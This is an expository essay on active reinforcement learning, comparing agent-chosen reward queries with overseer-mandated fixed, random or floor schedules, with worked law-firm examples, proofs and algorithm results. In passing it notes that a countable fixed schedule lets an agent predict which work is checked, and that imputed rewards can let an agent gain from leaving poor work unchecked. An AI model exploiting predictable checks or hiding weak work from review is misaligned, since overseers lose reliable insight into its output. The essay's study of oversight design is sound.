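# Who should decide when a learning agent's reward is checked: the agent or its overseer

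## Costly rewards and the choice of when to observe them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by scoring its actions. The agent acts, its environment responds, and a number called the reward measures how good the action was. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes it as a class of methods for tasks that require a sequence of decisions. The agent follows a policy, a rule that picks its next action from what it has observed so far, and the aim is to find a policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The standard set-up assumes that the agent sees every reward. This causes no problem in a video game, which displays its score automatically. But when the reward is an expert's judgement of a piece of work, providing it takes time or costs money, so someone has to decide which actions are judged.

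For example, an assistant built on a language model might write 1,000 research memos for a law firm. For each memo, it can work narrowly, from the documents the client sent, or widely, from a search of the case law. A senior lawyer can grade a memo from 0 to 10, but she has her own work to do, so nearly all the memos go out ungraded. The grade is the reward, the choice between narrow and wide is the action, and the rule the assistant uses to choose is the policy. Each memo is one episode, a self-contained piece of work. The horizon, the number of episodes the agent will act for, is 1,000. Since the method used on one memo has no effect on the next request, this is a multi-armed bandit, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning problem.

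Suppose narrow memos would average a grade of 6 and wide ones 7, though nobody knows this at the start. An assistant that always worked widely could expect 7,000 points over the run, and one that always worked narrowly 6,000. The gap of 1,000 points is the second assistant's regret: the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. (Few papers compare different ways of timing the grades head to head, and the law firm's numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. They measure nothing.)

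### Why a true reward is expensive

A single grade can take an expert an hour. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from paid occupations, professionals compared pieces of work in their own field without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The project also trained an automated grader, which was faster and cheaper and agreed with the experts 66% of the time. That is close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with one another, which shows that expert grades are noisy too.

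The firm also cannot buy a set of grades once and reuse it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explains why in *Efficient feedback*, using a question-answering system much like the law firm's assistant. When people score the answers a system gives, the scores apply only to those answers. Another system will give different answers, and even a single system's answers change as it learns, so people have to keep scoring them throughout training.

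*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a hypothetical medical trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate the outcome for each additional patient. After 200 patients, the two treatments look almost the same, so it is unclear whether the trial should continue. At some point another evaluation is not worth £5,000, but an ordinary bandit algorithm has no way to account for that cost.

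### The objective of active reinforcement learning

Active reinforcement learning makes room for it. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, work first presented at a workshop in 2016, give the agent two decisions at every step: what to do, and whether to look at the reward for doing it. Looking is a query, a request to see the true reward for an action or an episode. Each query has a cost, c, which comes off the agent's total. Over n rounds the agent tries to maximise

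total = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) − c × (number of queries)

where r₁ is the reward for the first action, r₂ for the second, and so on. The sum runs over *all* the rewards, including those the agent never saw. Schulze and Evans stress this in their own definition: a bad action that nobody checked still drags down the return, although the agent "will not be *knowingly* punished" for it. In place of the missing number the agent receives a blank, from which it learns nothing about the reward.

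Suppose the query cost c is 5 points in the law firm, and the assistant needs 40 grades, 20 on narrow memos and 20 on wide ones, to learn that wide is better. It then makes the other 960 memos wide. Its rewards come to 20 × 6 + 980 × 7 = 6,980 points, or 6,780 after subtracting 200 for the queries. Regret under this objective includes both query costs and lost reward, because the ideal agent always picks the best action without querying. The assistant's regret is therefore 220 points, of which only 20 come from writing narrow memos. An assistant that chose one type by coin toss at the start and never asked for a grade would have an expected regret of 500. One that made every memo wide and had them all graded would have a regret of 5,000, all from query costs.

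How often the agent should query depends on how c compares with the rewards at stake. At c = 0 the problem is an ordinary bandit, and the agent may as well query every time. If c is very large, the agent should never query and should act on its prior beliefs. In between, it should query only when the value of information, the expected gain in later reward from seeing one more reward now, exceeds c. Krueger and colleagues note that, for bandits, the optimal agent queries for a while and then stops for good.

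For simplicity, their formulation assumes that the reward arrives immediately and that every query costs the same amount, c, though Krueger and colleagues admit that keeping a person on call to answer immediately is itself a cost. It also assumes that the agent can ask only about its current action, so the assistant could not send last month's memo for grading. Other versions relax one or another of these assumptions. In *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025), for instance, the learner chooses an action and, separately, a set of actions whose feedback it will buy at c each, so it can pay to learn about an option it did not take.

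*Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes unseen rewards from sparse ones. With sparse rewards, the agent sees every reward but most are zero, as when the lawyer grades all 1,000 memos and nearly always writes 0. If the rewards are instead unseen, the memos still have their full worth to the client, but the assistant isn't told what it is. The paper gives a small example in which an agent walks along a row of cells to a goal and can press a button to turn on a monitor that shows its rewards. Running the monitor has a cost, so an agent that already knows the way does best to leave it off, walk to the goal and collect the reward without seeing it.

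### Who or what sets the moment

In active reinforcement learning, the agent decides when to observe its reward. In a 2016 post, *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, Christiano described a broader family of problems in which the agent sees its reward on only some episodes but has to do well on all of them. He distinguished a version with random labels, where chance determines which episodes come with feedback, from an active version, where the agent can request feedback on any episode. The aim in the active version is to keep both the number of requests and the total amount of training low.

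To measure savings in both episodes and feedback on one scale, Christiano suggested the score N + 1000F, where N is the number of episodes and F is the number of those with feedback. A lower score is better. A learner that became competent after 50,000 episodes, 100 of them with feedback, would score 150,000. One that needed 120,000 episodes but only 20 with feedback would score 140,000, which is slightly better despite the longer training. The 1,000 plays the same role as c, but Christiano's score measures only the training needed to reach a given standard, whereas the active reinforcement learning total also counts the rewards the agent collects while learning.

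Splitting the random side according to whether the agent could see a check coming, and adding a mixture, gives four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What sets the moment of a query | In the law firm | Can the agent reduce the number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-chosen queries | The agent's own policy | The assistant flags any memo it wants graded | Yes, to zero |
| Fixed intervals | A count | The lawyer grades every 25th memo | No |
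| Random selection | A chance draw | Each finished memo has a 1 in 25 chance of a grade | No |
| Query floor with extra requests | A count or a draw for the minimum, the agent for the rest | Each finished memo has a 1 in 50 chance of a grade, and the assistant may flag others | Only as far as the floor |

Fixed intervals and random selection are both overseer-mandated queries, because a rule outside the agent decides when to check. In the table, both produce 40 grades per 1,000 memos, exactly for fixed intervals and on average for random selection. But when every 25th memo is graded, an agent that can count knows which ones will be.

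*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) is a recent example of a fixed schedule. Its learner routes each request to one of several language models (the "experts") and evaluates each model after a set number of uses. When evaluation costs differ between models, this number is proportional to the cost, so a model that costs twice as much to evaluate is used twice as many times between evaluations. Because uses are counted separately for each model, the learner still has some influence over when the next evaluation happens through its choice of model.

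Christiano proposed a random schedule in *Human in the counterfactual loop*. Whenever an autonomous system needs human feedback, it tosses a coin with a very small chance of heads, perhaps one in 100,000. On heads it consults a person, whose answer may arrive long after the decision. Either way, it acts on its prediction of what the person would have said. Other schedules fall between the two kinds. *Contextual Pandora's Box* (2022) divides time into blocks of k rounds and pays for one observation at a random moment in each block, so the cost is c for every k rounds. With blocks of 25 memos, the firm would pay for 40 grades, and the assistant would know that one memo in each block would be graded, but not which one.

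A query floor is a minimum rate of queries that the agent cannot lower. The agent can query more often than this, so the arrangement has two settings, the minimum rate and the cost of extra queries.

### Timing, payment and the value of an unseen reward

Discussions of costly rewards tend to mix three questions that a designer can answer separately: who decides when to query a reward, who bears the cost of the query, and what value an unseen reward receives.

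In the law firm, the lawyer loses the hour spent grading, whatever the software does. When an agent is said to "pay" for a query, the designer is only subtracting c from the number the agent maximises. The designer could let the agent choose when to query and subtract nothing, but then the agent would have no reason to turn down any grade that might teach it something. The firm would need some other limit, such as a budget of 40 grades for the year. Subtracting c for queries the agent doesn't control achieves very little. If the lawyer grades every 25th memo regardless of what the assistant does, the total deduction is 200 points under every policy the assistant could follow, so the best policy stays the same.

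Rewards the agent doesn't see can still count toward the worth of its work. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves the room. The agent no longer sees any reward, but its task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would have given the same rewards if present. The total reward in active reinforcement learning counts unseen rewards at their true value.

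The training procedure uses the other number. An algorithm that adjusts the policy after each memo can discard the ungraded memos, which slows learning, or it can fill in their missing rewards. It can fill them in with zero, an average, or the output of a reward model, which is a learned predictor of the true reward. Any value substituted for an unobserved reward is an imputed reward, and the choice of value can affect whether an agent gains by leaving its poor work unchecked.

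Training of language models already relies on imputed rewards. *MemReward* (2026) used true rewards for 20% of the model's attempts at mathematics, question-answering and coding tasks, and predicted the rest from similar attempts whose reward was known. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 96.6% of the performance of the paper's "Oracle" comparison, and one with 3 billion reached 97.3%. *TraPO* (2025) also computes the reward differently depending on whether a reference answer exists, and reports results close to fully supervised training with 10% of the labels. These results are encouraging for imputation, but they don't show whether the agent or its overseer should pick the 10% or 20%.

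### Two positions

One position is that the agent should decide when to query its reward, because queries should be used where they teach the most and the agent is best placed to judge where that is. Schulze and Evans present active reinforcement learning as the counterpart of active learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm decides which examples a person should label. Christiano's *Efficient feedback* likewise favors directing human attention to the cases most likely to be informative, rather than to every case or a random subset. On this view, the overseer's job is to state the query cost honestly and answer the agent's queries.

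The other position is that the agent should not control when its reward is checked, and Christiano has written the clearest statement of this one too. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* he proposes that people label a random subset of a system's decisions for as long as the system is in use, selected after each decision is made and in a way the system cannot predict. Any decision might then be used for training, and good behaviour on the checked cases has to carry over to the unchecked ones. He expects this to be overkill for most present purposes and offers it as a model for extreme cases. A milder version sets only a minimum level of querying and lets the agent request whatever it likes above that.

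## Why an optimal agent asks early and then stops

Krueger and colleagues explain why the optimal agent in a bandit stops querying for good. If the agent skips a query, it doesn't see that round's reward, so it enters the next round with the same information and one fewer round in which to use anything it might learn. So a query that wasn't worth c in one round can't be worth c in the next.

The last step relies on information being worth at least as much when the agent has more time left. This holds because an agent with an extra round could follow the plan it would have used for the shorter period, then use the final round to take whichever option looks best by then.

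A front-loaded schedule puts all of the agent's queries at the start. The agent can decide after seeing each reward whether to query again, so it need not fix the number of queries in advance. Once it skips a query, however, it has no reason to start again.

### An example with one query

In an invented problem, an agent chooses between two options in each of 100 rounds. It knows that the safe option gives a reward of 0.5 every round. The unknown option gives either 0 every round or 1 every round, and the agent considers the two equally likely. A single query of the unknown option reveals which, and each query subtracts 5 from the agent's total reward.

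An agent that never asks expects 0.5 a round whichever option it picks, or 50 in all. Now suppose it tries the unknown option in round 1 and pays to see the reward. It still expects 0.5 from that round. For the other 99 rounds it collects 1 a round if the query showed a 1, and goes back to the safe 0.5 if it showed a 0, which averages 0.75. Its expected total is 0.5 + 99 × 0.75 − 5 = 69.75, so asking gains 19.75. For a horizon of n rounds,

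gain from asking first = 0.25(n − 1) − c

Each round of delay loses 0.25, because the agent has one round fewer in which to use the answer.

| Round in which the agent asks | Rounds left to use the answer | Gain over never asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 19.75 |
| 21 | 79 | 14.75 |
| 41 | 59 | 9.75 |
| 61 | 39 | 4.75 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | −5 |

Asking is worthwhile only if n is greater than 1 + 4c, which is 21 here. An agent with 20 rounds left should pick an option and never find out whether it chose well. Schulze and Evans describe the same kind of threshold in a bandit with noisy rewards, where one option succeeds 20% of the time, the other 80%, and each query subtracts 0.5 from the agent's reward. When the horizon is short enough, the optimal agent picks at random and never queries. With 12 rounds, querying is worthwhile, and with 30 or 50, the optimal agent is certain to query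 in the first few rounds.

### Proof by exchange

The result also holds for any number of options and for noisy rewards. Take any plan in which the agent chooses option A in round t without querying, then makes its next query in round s, where it chooses option B. The agent sees no reward from round t until that query, so when it chooses B it knows nothing that it didn't know at round t. It could have queried B at round t instead.

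If we swap the two rounds, the agent chooses B with a query at round t and A without a query at round s. The expected total is unchanged, because each option's average reward is the same in every round and c is still subtracted once. But the agent now learns the reward for B after round t instead of after round s. It can ignore this earlier information and do as well as before, or use it and perhaps do better, so the new plan is at least as good as the old one. Because the number of rounds is finite, repeating the swap eventually moves every query ahead of every round without one. So for every plan, there is a front-loaded plan that does at least as well.

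When c is greater than zero, querying late is strictly worse than querying early. After all the swaps, the agent reaches the round with option A knowing everything it will ever know. If none of that knowledge could make it prefer another option in that round, A was the best choice whatever the queries showed, and the agent should have chosen A throughout and made no queries. So if a set of queries is worth making, the agent should make them all at the start.

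*The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proves a version in which the price of an observation depends on the option. A learner minimising regret still loses nothing by requesting all its observations in an initial phase. The exchange works there too, because it only needs each option's price to be the same in every round, so that moving a query of B to an earlier round doesn't change its price.

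### The premises

The proof assumes that average rewards stay fixed, that the agent knows its horizon, that the query cost stays constant over time, and that the agent learns nothing from rounds in which it doesn't query. The agent's behaviour depends on whether it believes these assumptions. An agent that believes average rewards are fixed will stop asking even if they are drifting, and the drift can make its old answers wrong.

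The result also holds under discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the example has no final round, but each round counts for 1% less than the one before. The rounds after the first then have a combined weight of 99, and asking first again gains 0.25 × 99 − 5 = 19.75. The exchange argument no longer works as it stands, because moving a query forward also moves its cost to a round that counts for more. The shorter argument still works. After a skipped round, the agent has the same information and the same discounted future, so if skipping was best before, it is still best, and the agent asks either in the first round or never.

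When the agent doesn't know how long a project will last, it can do better by asking later. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of ending after 10 rounds and a 10% chance of running for 1,000, with the same two options and the same 5 points subtracted for a query. After the first round, the agent expects another 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 999 = 108 rounds, so asking at once gains 0.25 × 108 − 5 = 22 points on average. If it instead waits until round 11 and asks only if the project is still running, the answer is useful for 989 rounds and gains 242.25 points. The project lasts that long a tenth of the time, so waiting is worth about 24.2 points, more than asking at once. The agent gives up a little reward in the first ten rounds but avoids the 5-point deduction nine times in ten.

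The difference arises because surviving ten rounds raises the number of rounds the agent can expect to have left. Statisticians studied the same issue in an older problem, in which an agent chooses between an option whose success rate it knows and one whose rate it doesn't. The agent sees every reward, but the known option teaches it nothing, so choosing that option is like skipping a query. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, let the value of a success vary from round to round and proved that, if these weights are "regular", an agent that chooses the known option once should keep choosing it. Weights are regular if the total weight still to come, divided by the weight of the current round, never rises. With a fixed horizon this ratio falls by one each round, and with steady discounting it stays constant. In the uncertain project, where the weight of a round is the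 chance of reaching it, the ratio falls from 109 to 100 over the first ten rounds and then jumps to 990.

A falling query cost can also justify waiting. If the cost drops from 5 to 2 after ten rounds, an agent that waits loses 2.5 points to delay and saves 3, so its gain rises from 19.75 to 20.25. A lower cost can even make querying worthwhile again. In the original example, no query is worthwhile after round 80 at a cost of 5, but a query in round 90 at a cost of 1 would gain 0.25 × 10 − 1 = 1.5. This could easily happen at the law firm, where an hour of the senior lawyer's time costs less in a quiet week. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a person could set the query cost according to the situation, in which case an agent might have good reason to ask late.

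The agent may also learn something useful without querying. In a bandit, a client might complain after an unqueried round, which could make a query worthwhile after all. In tasks with several steps, the agent usually sees where its actions lead even when it doesn't see their rewards. Krueger and colleagues point out that the optimal agent sometimes learns these dynamics before it learns anything about rewards, so that it can choose its queries better.

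For example, suppose there are ten doors. Nine lead to rooms with a known reward of 0.5, and one leads to a room where the reward is either always 0 or always 1. The agent sees which room it has entered, but must decide before opening a door whether to query. If it queries at every new door until it finds the unusual room, it will make 5.5 queries on average and lose 27.5 points. The optimal agent instead opens doors without querying until it finds the room, then goes back and queries once, losing 5 points and about one round.

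### How many queries come first

The result establishes that an optimal agent should ask early and then stop, but not how many times it should ask. Krueger and colleagues note that, for rewards of 0 or 1, dynamic programming can find the optimal stopping point exactly by working backwards from the final round through every state of knowledge the agent could be in. With K options and n rounds, the number of states grows like n to the power 2K. With two options and 10,000 rounds, there are on the order of 10¹⁶ states, so in practice designers rely on approximations.

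Suppose two options differ by an average reward of Δ per round, and each query has a cost of c. Telling the options apart takes about 1/Δ² queries, for a total query cost of c/Δ². An agent that doesn't tell them apart could lose Δ in each of n rounds, or nΔ in total. The hardest gap is the one at which these two losses are equal, Δ = (c/n)^(1/3). The agent then needs about (n/c)^(2/3) queries, and its regret is about c^(1/3) × n^(2/3). For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, this means about 290 queries if the query cost is 2 and 34 if it is 50. With eight times as many rounds, the number of queries only quadruples, so the agent checks a smaller share of its work.

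Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, proved that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate in the worst case. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* later reached a matching rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the best option depends on the situation. In an ordinary bandit, worst-case regret grows only with the square root of n. Krueger and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent loses when it compares two nearly equal options. Trying the slightly worse option in an ordinary bandit loses only the small gap between them, but when observations cost c, each comparison loses at least c, however small the gap.

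Tucker and colleagues also found that a non-adaptive algorithm, one that doesn't adjust its exploration to the rewards it sees, can match the best possible growth rate of regret. An overseer who knew the horizon and the query cost could therefore set a front-loaded schedule in advance, and in the worst case the agent's regret would grow no faster than if it chose its own queries. Any advantage from letting the agent decide would have to come from easier problems, where it can see early that one option is clearly better, or from constant factors that the growth rate doesn't reflect.

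### The mind-changing cost heuristic

When deciding whether to stop, the agent has to value several queries together. If it asks only whether one more query is worth c, it will usually stop too soon. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and the agent has seen ten from each of two options, with averages of 0.6 and 0.5. One more success would raise the weaker option's average to 6/11, or 0.545, which is still below 0.6. So a single query of that option can't change the agent's choice and, judged on its own, is worth nothing. But three successes in a row would bring the average to 8/13, or 0.615, and put the weaker option ahead.

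The *mind-changing cost heuristic* of Krueger and colleagues does this with a rough estimate, m, of how many successive queries it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best:

m = 2 × ((T + 1) × Δ)², rounded up, and at least 1

Here T is the number of rewards the agent has seen from the weaker option, and Δ is the gap between the two estimated averages. With T = 10 and Δ = 0.1 the formula gives 2.42, which rounds up to 3. The agent then queries only if

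c × m < α × R

where R is the regret it expects if it commits to the leading option now for all the remaining rounds, and α is a number the designer tunes. The left side is the price of changing the agent's mind, and the right side is what a wrong choice would cost. When the inequality fails, the agent commits to the leading option and never queries again.

Suppose that in the example committing now would lose an expected 0.02 per round, and α is 1. With a query cost of 2, the total query cost of changing the agent's mind is 6 points, so the agent keeps asking if more than 300 rounds remain. With a query cost of 50, it keeps asking only if more than 7,500 rounds remain. The total query cost of changing its mind also rises steeply as evidence accumulates. If the gap is still 0.1 after 40 rewards from the weaker option, m rises to 34, while R tends to fall because fewer rounds remain and the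 weaker option is less likely to be the better one.

Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic over 10,000 rounds with rewards of 0 or 1, at query costs of 2 and 50. They compared it with three other rules:

- a "knowledge gradient" rule, which estimates the value of several queries in succession;
- a rule that queries in round t with probability 1/t;
- a rule that stops once a standard bandit algorithm has settled on one option.

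The heuristic never quite beat the best of its rivals, but it performed more consistently across the two query costs. The last two rules ignore the query cost c and sometimes did badly as a result. The 1/t rule, for instance, makes about ten queries in 10,000 rounds whatever the cost. It never formally stops querying, but it too asks mostly near the start, making about half its queries in the first 75 rounds.

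Another test had six options, one with a success rate of 0.7, one with 0.5 and four with 0.4, and each query cost 2. Choosing an option at random and keeping it would give an expected regret of about 2,300 over 10,000 rounds, while querying every round would cost 20,000. Krueger and colleagues compared the heuristic with a rule that stopped querying after a preset number of rounds. The heuristic had slightly lower regret and was less sensitive to the choice of α than the other rule was to its stopping time. The lower sensitivity is an advantage because a designer who doesn't know the success rates has no good way to choose a stopping time. But the simulations were small, and Krueger and colleagues describe their experiments as limited in scope.

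The heuristic did less well when Schulze and Evans adapted it to tasks with several steps. Their version replaces m with a tuned constant and R with an upper limit on what the agent could still gain. Without careful tuning, it queried far too much. On 25 randomly generated tasks, it averaged a return of 48.5, compared with 55.7 for a simpler rule that queries each action the first N times it comes up.

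*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes a learner that asks people questions to find out what they want. It decides when to stop by weighing the information it expects from a question against a penalty for asking it. In tests with simulated users across four control tasks, this rule ended the questions when the total information gained minus the total penalty was close to its maximum. This measure of success counts information for its own sake, whereas an active reinforcement learning agent benefits only from information that can improve its later choices.

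### Agents that pay for other kinds of observation

Agents can also learn through training to stop buying information. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a language-model agent that must pick one of 14 candidates and can pay to inspect them first. Before training, the model identified the best candidate early but went on to inspect all 14. The inspections cost 134 and the candidate was worth 93.29, so it lost 40.71. After training, it stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, chose the same candidate and gained 66.29. This is a single pair of runs, and the later inspections cost much more than the early ones. The agent was also inspecting options before choosing, rather than asking for the reward of an action it had already taken.

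Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, studied agents that always receive their reward but lose points each time they measure their state. When an agent doesn't measure, it estimates its new state from the transitions it has already measured. In one test, the agent had to walk along a chain of states to a goal worth 1 point, and each measurement took away 0.05 points. In fewer than 30 episodes, it stopped measuring and relied entirely on its own estimates. On a grid representing a frozen lake, it took an average of 18.5 steps per episode at the end of training and measured its state 10.5 times. A standard learner, which had to measure at every step, took 14 steps and 14 measurements. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) analyses a more general problem, in which the agent's actions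 affect when it next sees the state.

The drift towards fewer measurements has much the same cause as the front-loaded schedule. The rules for moving between states were fixed in these tests, so each measurement left less to learn, while the penalty for measuring stayed the same. Bellinger and colleagues also gave measuring a higher initial value, so that their agent started with a preference for it. When they made this preference too small in a chain where moves sometimes went the wrong way, the agent relied on its estimates before they were accurate. It lost track of where it was and needed more steps and more measurements than an agent with a stronger initial preference.

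That agent could still see its rewards, so its mistakes lowered the numbers it was learning from. An agent that stops querying its *rewards* too early has no such signal. In a bandit where it learns nothing from unqueried rounds, it can keep choosing the worse option until the last round without seeing any evidence that it is wrong.

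## The case for letting the agent choose

An agent that chooses its own queries may stop too early, but it has information that its overseer usually lacks about which rewards are still uncertain and which of those could change what it does next. A reward is worth checking only if it meets both conditions. Suppose half of the law firm's memos concern contracts and half concern tax, and the assistant has received 30 grades for contract memos but only two for tax memos. If the lawyer grades every 25th memo, about half of her remaining hours will go to contract memos, where another grade will probably change nothing. The assistant could send her only the tax memos instead.

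In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano argues for choosing informative cases partly on safety grounds. He thinks that training methods with more human interaction tend to be easier to control but are held back by its expense. If each hour of a person's time teaches the system more, those methods become more practical.

### Rewards that cannot change a decision

Some rewards aren't worth checking, even when the agent is very unsure of them. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the starting position in chess, which they call an *unavoidable* state. Every game passes through it exactly once, so a reward there adds the same amount to the total under every policy, and knowing it can't help the agent choose between policies.

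Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small tasks in which the agent knows where each action leads but doesn't know the rewards. In Late Fork, the agent passes through a row of states with one available action each, then chooses between two actions in the last state. It should query only there. In Early Fork, the choice comes first, and each branch leads through more states with no choices. Every reward along a branch affects which branch is better, so the agent should query everywhere. The long-Y environment of Krueger and colleagues resembles Late Fork. It is ten steps long and splits only at the end, so the agent should query only the two states at the tips.

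A rule that treats all steps alike does badly in tasks like Late Fork. In an invented example, nine unavoidable steps lead to one choice between two options, and the agent needs 20 rewards from each option to tell them apart. If it queries only at the choice, it needs 40 queries. A rule that checks one step in ten at random needs about 400, because nine in ten checks fall on unavoidable steps. Checking exactly every tenth step could be worse. Each episode has ten steps, so the check would fall on the same step every time, and from nine of the ten possible starting points it would never reach the choice.

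An overseer with a map of the task could avoid this waste by checking only the last step. The agent has the advantage when it knows the task better than the overseer does, or when the steps worth checking change as it learns.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether an agent could find the useful queries for itself. Their agent set the number of times to query each action in each state with the formula

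number of queries = k × E × VOI ÷ c

where E is the number of episodes left, c is the query cost and k is a setting that controls how eager the agent is to query. VOI, the value of information, is the expected gain per episode from knowing that reward exactly. The agent estimated it by comparing two policies, one planned with the reward known and one without. If knowing the reward would gain 0.05 per episode over 4,096 episodes, then with k = 1 the formula gives about 205 queries at a cost of 1 and 20 at a cost of 10. For an unavoidable state the two policies are identical, so the formula gives zero.

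They ran this agent for 4,096 episodes at query costs of 1 and 10. They compared it with simpler rules that queried every action a fixed number of times, and with an agent that simulated several such numbers before each episode and used the best one. In the long-Y environment, the value-of-information agents did better because they skipped queries in the unavoidable states. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, they earned higher rewards than the simulating agent but made so many queries that they did worse overall. Results in a small grid were similar. At the higher query cost, an agent that never queried did remarkably well in the chain, which Krueger and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of the task and the agent's optimistic initial beliefs.

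The value-of-information agents also made relatively few of their queries in the early episodes, when an answer stays useful longest. They estimated the value of each query from a single possible environment, drawn at random from their beliefs, and in many such environments a valuable reward looks worthless. Krueger and colleagues warn against treating the results as a rigorous evaluation, but the results suggest that an agent can choose well where to query and still judge poorly how much to query.

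### Savings in bandits

In *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Merlis, Efroni and Mannor (2021) measured how much an agent saves by adapting its queries when the problem is easier than the worst case. They define regret as lost reward only, count queries separately, and don't assume the agent knows its horizon.

Their algorithm, BuFALU, keeps a confidence interval for each option, a range that very probably contains the option's true average reward. In each round it does the following:

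1. It picks as leader the option whose interval has the highest lower end.
2. It picks as challenger the option, among the rest, whose interval has the highest upper end.
3. If the two intervals don't overlap, it chooses the leader without a query.
4. If they do overlap, it chooses and queries whichever option has the wider interval, unless the remaining uncertainty is below a tolerance, ε. In that case it chooses the leader without a query.

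Suppose the leader's interval runs from 0.60 to 0.80 and the challenger's from 0.35 to 0.65. The intervals overlap and the challenger's is wider, so the agent chooses the challenger and queries its reward. If further queries narrow that interval to 0.42 to 0.58, the agent goes back to the leader and stops querying. The formula widens every interval slightly as the rounds pass, so the agent queries again when the intervals next overlap.

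When there is a single best option, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. An agent that runs for a million rounds instead of 10,000 makes about 1.5 times as many queries. At the worst-case rate, where the gap between options shrinks as the horizon grows, it would make more than 21 times as many.

An overseer can't get the same reduction in queries by setting a logarithmic limit in advance. The agent needs roughly 1/Δ² queries of each option to detect a gap of Δ. If the overseer allows ln(t) queries of each option by round t, the agent must wait about e^(1/Δ²) rounds to get that many. Ignoring constant factors, this takes 55 rounds for a gap of 0.5 but about 72 billion for a gap of 0.2. Merlis and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret that is exponential in this way. An overseer who knew the smallest gap could set a safe number of queries, but usually the agent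 has to discover the gap from the rewards.

The saving in queries disappears when two options are equally good. The agent can never rule out that one is very slightly better, and Merlis and colleagues prove that any algorithm with reliably low regret must then make more than a logarithmic number of queries. The extra queries are wasted, since either option would do. A designer who knows the smallest gap in the problem can avoid them by keeping ε just below it.

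In a simulation of 100,000 rounds, one option always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. BuFALU made about 1/150 as many queries as the algorithms it was compared with, but its regret was four times as large. Merlis and colleagues calculate that this trade is worthwhile whenever making a query is as bad as losing more than 0.0025 in reward, or 0.25% of the best option's reward. When they added a second option that always gave 1, BuFALU made as many queries as the other algorithms.

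An overseer can also limit the total number of queries and let the agent decide when to make them. Efroni, Merlis and colleagues studied agents whose query budget may grow over time in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (2021). Under their rule, the agent queries only if its confidence interval for the chosen action is wider than a threshold proportional to 1/√B, where B is the total budget released so far. In a simple bandit, this roughly means that the agent may use an equal share of the budget on each option. If 40 grades had been released and there were two kinds of memo, the assistant would request a grade only for a kind that had received fewer than 20.

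An agent could instead use every query as soon as it becomes available. Efroni and colleagues found that this greedy approach does surprisingly well when situations arrive at random and the budget doesn't depend on them. It can fail badly when the budget and the situations are linked. Suppose the lawyer has time to grade a memo on about half the days, always the days when a contract memo comes in. An assistant that uses each grade immediately will see only contract grades and learn nothing about tax memos. In a problem of this form, Efroni and colleagues prove that the greedy agent's regret is at least a quarter of the number of rounds. With their rule, the assistant stops asking about contracts once its estimate is precise enough and saves the remaining grades for tax. Its regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

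They also extended the rule to tasks with several steps, where the overseer sets the total number of queries and the agent chooses which steps to query based on its uncertainty. One query per episode was enough for worst-case regret to grow at the same rate as if the agent saw the reward for every step.

Tucker and colleagues tested selective querying on records from Yahoo's front page, where an algorithm chose one of 20 articles to show each visitor. Their algorithm requested a reward only if seeing it would lower an upper limit on future regret by more than the query cost. Over 1,000 rounds, at query costs of 0.01 and 0.1, it did as well as a linear model trained in advance on all the data with no query costs. A version with a preset number of queries did poorly because it requested more rewards than it needed. Part of that difference may be due to the cautious worst-case formula used to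 set the number. Even so, two methods with the same worst-case growth rate can perform very differently on ordinary data.

### Why common learning methods fail to ask

These savings depend on the agent judging correctly what a query is worth. Schulze and Evans show that many standard learning methods get this wrong and some never query at all.

One such method is optimism, in which the agent assumes the best about whatever it doesn't know. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5 and an untried option B could give anything up to 1. An optimistic agent chooses B. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it then sees B's reward and corrects its estimate if B is poor. But suppose the agent can see the reward only by making a query, which subtracts c from its total. It plans as if it already knew that B gives 1, so it expects a query to lose c and reveal nothing new. It therefore chooses B without a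 query, doesn't see the reward, and keeps its mistaken estimate for the rest of the run.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which no query is possible. An agent can go right to a snake, up to gold bars, or left to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but it can never observe what is on the left. An optimistic agent would go left every time. The paper recommends pessimism about rewards the agent can never observe, which here means taking the gold.

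Thompson sampling fails for the same reason as optimism. The agent draws one possible set of rewards at random from its beliefs and acts as if that set were true. It may draw a different set next time, but while it treats any one set as true, it has no reason to give up anything for information.

Temporal-difference learning fails in the same way for a different reason. The learner keeps a running estimate of each action's value and adjusts it towards the rewards that follow. If choosing an option is worth 6 points and a query deducts 5, then choosing it with a query is worth 1. The query never changes which state comes next, so an action always has a lower value with a query than without one, and the learner learns to avoid querying. In the earlier example with 100 rounds, asking first gained 19.75 points on average, but this learner would record only the loss of 5. An agent that looks just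 one query ahead does take account of the information a query provides, but it usually stops querying too soon.

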